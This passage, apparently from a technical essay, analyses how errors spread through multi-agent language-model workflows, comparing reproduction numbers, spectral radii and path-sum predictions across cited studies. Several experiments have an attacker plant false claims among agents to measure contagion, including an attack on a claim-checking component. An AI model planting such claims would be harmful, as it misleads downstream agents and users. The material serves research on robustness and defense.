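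In the experiments, six agents built from three models (GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max) answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds while an attacker inserted false claims. Jamshidi summarizes the spread with a *reproduction number*, by analogy with disease, and treats values below 1 as a sign that false claims will die out. The growth factor compares the share of false claims in the last round with that in the first.

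| Arrangement | Defense | Reproduction number | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | no | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| Ring | yes | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| Fully connected | no | 1.13 | 1.37 |
| Fully connected | yes | 0.81 | 1.01 |
| A few highly connected hubs | no | 1.21 | 1.45 |
| A few highly connected hubs | yes | 0.92 | 1.12 |

Errors grew in three of the four cases with a reproduction number below 1. This does not prove that the growth was non-normal, because the reproduction number is the average row sum of the influence matrix, which may differ from its spectral radius. In a ring, equal influences would make the matrix normal and the two numbers equal, so the growth in a ring must come from unequal influences or from new errors.

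Some of the figures are also inconsistent. Jamshidi reports that an attack on the component that checks claims raises the false share from 0.089 to 0.164, a factor of 1.84, but gives the growth factor as 1.45. The reproduction number without an attack is 0.34 in one table and 0.04 in another. The ordering of the arrangements may still be right, but the exact values deserve little weight.

A threshold of 1 can also be wrong in the opposite direction. *Contagion Networks* (Liu, 2026) studies how agents that grade each other's work spread their preferences for certain reasoning styles. Liu's matrix has ones on its diagonal to represent each agent's influence on itself. As Liu acknowledges, its spectral radius then exceeds 1 in a fully connected system, however weakly the agents influence each other.

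Liu measured a spectral radius of about 1.4 for three DeepSeek agents that all graded one another. Without the 1s on the matrix's diagonal, it would be 0.4, which means that influence passed between agents shrinks at each step, so 1.4 is not a growth rate in the usual sense. Some effect did accumulate, because the agents' choice of reasoning styles became more concentrated. In a chain of the same agents, only 1.3 percent of the influence remained after two links.

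### Old errors and new ones

A chain can also end with a large error because each agent adds a new error, as happened in an experiment in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Parks and Alharthi, 2026). Agents built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, had to update a number and two other values by fixed rules for twelve steps. In the chain, a single agent carried out each step. In the star, four agents made proposals and a judge combined them. In the mesh, four agents criticized each other's proposals and then voted.

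Parks and Alharthi calculated the spectral radius of a matrix that adds up influence over paths of every length, giving longer paths less weight. They compared the spectral radius with results from 100 trials of each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Spectral radius | Total error over twelve steps | Change in final value after a planted error of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | 2,094 | 238 |
| Mesh | 10 | 1,241 | 247 |
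| Star | 10 | 1,184 | 444 |

The chain had the lowest spectral radius and the largest total error. Parks and Alharthi attribute the larger error to new mistakes at each step, which partly average out across four agents but not with a single agent. If the mistakes are independent and pass on unchanged, the typical error after t steps grows as √t, and the total over T steps grows as T^1.5. Averaging over four agents should halve that total. The measured totals for the mesh and star were 59 and 57 percent of the chain's, so the explanation roughly fits the results without any amplification.

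Longer chains would be a stronger test. Going from 12 to 24 steps should multiply the total error by 2.8 if errors only accumulate, but by more than 100 if each step also magnifies them by a factor of 1.5.

The last column is weak evidence of amplification, even though a planted error of 15 was followed by a difference of 238 or more. The agents generated their text with some randomness, so two runs would differ even without a planted error, and the chain's average error per step was already 175. Only a comparison between pairs of unmodified runs could show how much of the 238 came from the planted error. The comparison of rankings is also weak evidence, as Parks and Alharthi stress, because two random rankings of three items agree perfectly one time in six.

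### Adding up finite paths

The spectral radius describes what happens after many repetitions, but most agent workflows stop after a few steps. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, therefore calculate only the effects that can occur before the workflow ends. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the same task twice, once normally and once with an error inserted.
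2. For each agent, score how much its input and output differ between the two runs. Another language model gives a score from 0 to 1 for each of four kinds of error, such as false facts and irrelevance.
3. Fit one matrix for how earlier messages affect the agent's input, and another for how its input affects its output.
4. Multiply these matrices along every path through the workflow and add the results.

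If W contains all the fitted links and the longest path has L links, the sum is

S = I + W + W² + … + W^L

If agents send work back for revision, the method treats each round as a new set of agents, so the workflow always has a last step and the method does not need to assume long-run stability. For the five-agent chain, the lower-left entry of the sum is 5.1, which measures growth that the eigenvalues do not show.

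Yu and colleagues tested the method on questions that require facts from several documents, using three Qwen models and six kinds of workflow. They compared it with a direct fit from the inserted error to the final output, and this fit ignores the agents in between.

| | Path method | Direct fit |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between predicted and actual ranking | 0.83 to 0.85 | 0.36 to 0.58 |
| Average error of the predicted scores | 0.22 to 0.24 | 0.25 to 0.26 |

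The method is good at predicting which conditions spread errors most, but hardly better than the direct fit at predicting how large the errors become. A broader benchmark covered seven subject areas and three sets of multi-document questions, including the set used in the main test. Across this benchmark, the ranking correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 and the average error from 0.02 to 0.49. The weaker result matters more here because a safety limit concerns the size of an error.

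Yu and colleagues do not report the gain of each link, so we cannot tell from their results whether any agent magnified errors. Their accuracy figures suggest that errors at a single agent usually did little harm. A false fact in one agent's input lowered the accuracy of final answers by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, while the same fact in the input shared by all agents lowered it by 16 to 27 points. Agents can correct one another only if some of them have correct information.

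Their matrices contain no negative numbers, so errors that arrive by two routes always add up. Song and Cai (2027), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, use a similar sum over paths but allow negative effects, so a bias can grow, shrink or cancel. Suppose one route from the first agent to the last has a gain of 1.3 and another 0.7. The total is 2.0 if both errors push the answer the same way and 0.6 if they push it in opposite directions. A method that scores only the size of a change cannot distinguish these cases.

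### Measured damping

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest report of shrinking errors. The researchers ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three, on ten subjects from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each agent received the question and all earlier answers. The researchers split every answer into individual claims and scored how poorly reference facts supported them. From the first agent to the last, the average score fell from 0.413 to 0.345 in the shorter chains and from 0.422 to 0.272 in the longer ones. The drop in the longer chains corresponds to a gain of about 0.8 per link.

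The decrease may be due to differences between the models rather than their positions in the chain. Each model's average score matches the average for one position to six decimal places, so each model seems to have kept the same position throughout, with GPT-5.3 first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. LLaMA might have scored lower in any position. Changing the order of the models would separate the two explanations.

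Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 in the three-agent chains, despite the lower scores. Jamshidi and colleagues followed individual claims and found that agents corrected or weakened 54.6 percent of them at each link but deleted or wrongly "corrected" another 15.2 percent, so some of the improvement in scores came from leaving claims out.

At each link, however, 7.3 percent of claims got worse, so an average gain below 1 can hide a minority of errors that grow. If the links were independent, about one claim in 35,000 would get worse at four links in a row. The true rate could be much higher, because a claim that misleads one language model may well mislead the next. These rare failures would come from variation between claims rather than from non-normality.

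### Doubts about linear models of text

A linear model approximates a drone's behavior well if the deviation is small enough. This is not guaranteed for text, because errors in text cannot be made arbitrarily small. For example, the year in a report is either right or wrong, and the next agent either relies on it or does not. Yu and colleagues caution that their formula does not mean that text generation is linear.

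Scores with an upper limit also limit how much growth can be measured. On a scale from 0 to 1, an error that starts at 0.3 cannot grow fivefold. A chain could therefore appear to have a gain below 1 merely because the planted error was already large. Small planted errors would show growth better, but a language model has more difficulty scoring them reliably.

Size may not determine how far an error spreads. When Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim as a plain message, it rarely reached the final product in most of their tests, but the same kind of claim spread widely when its wording suited the agents' task. A model with one fixed gain per link cannot describe both results.

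Two simple experiments would show whether a linear model is adequate for a given system. Researchers could introduce two errors separately and then together, and check whether the combined effect equals the sum of their separate effects. They could also double a small error in one number and check whether the final error doubles.

### Why incident reports would seldom identify temporary growth

Reports on accidents with robots, vehicles and aircraft rarely contain the data needed to identify temporary growth. Suppose a car in a long line brakes hard and the car behind hits it. In the simple cruise-control model, each car's worst swing comes about 2.3 seconds after that of the car ahead, so a swing takes about 46 seconds to pass through twenty cars. Event recorders in American cars have traditionally stored only about the last five seconds before a crash. The record would show hard braking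 and a short gap, and the investigator would probably name following distance or a slow reaction as the cause.

To tell temporary growth from instability, the investigator would also need the matrix of the loop at the time of the failure. Wu could compute one for a simulated drone, but a damaged machine and a short recording seldom provide enough data. Aviation has a term for harmful feedback between a pilot and an aircraft, *pilot-induced oscillation*. Such an oscillation usually continues or grows until the pilot changes what they are doing, which suggests an unstable loop rather than temporary growth.

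Failures caused by ordinary noise leave even less evidence. No single disturbance in the record would stand out as the cause, so investigators might describe the failure as unexplained.

Language-model agents are easier to investigate because developers can store their messages in full. A developer can correct one message, rerun the rest of the workflow, and see whether the failure disappears. However, the agent whose text changed most is often not the source of the failure. When Yu and colleagues disabled an agent at the start of a workflow, that agent showed the largest change in 43 percent of cases. Subtracting the change that each agent had inherited from earlier ones raised this to 77 percent. The disabled agent produced only a placeholder, which is an artificial and obvious fault, so subtler errors would probably be harder to trace.
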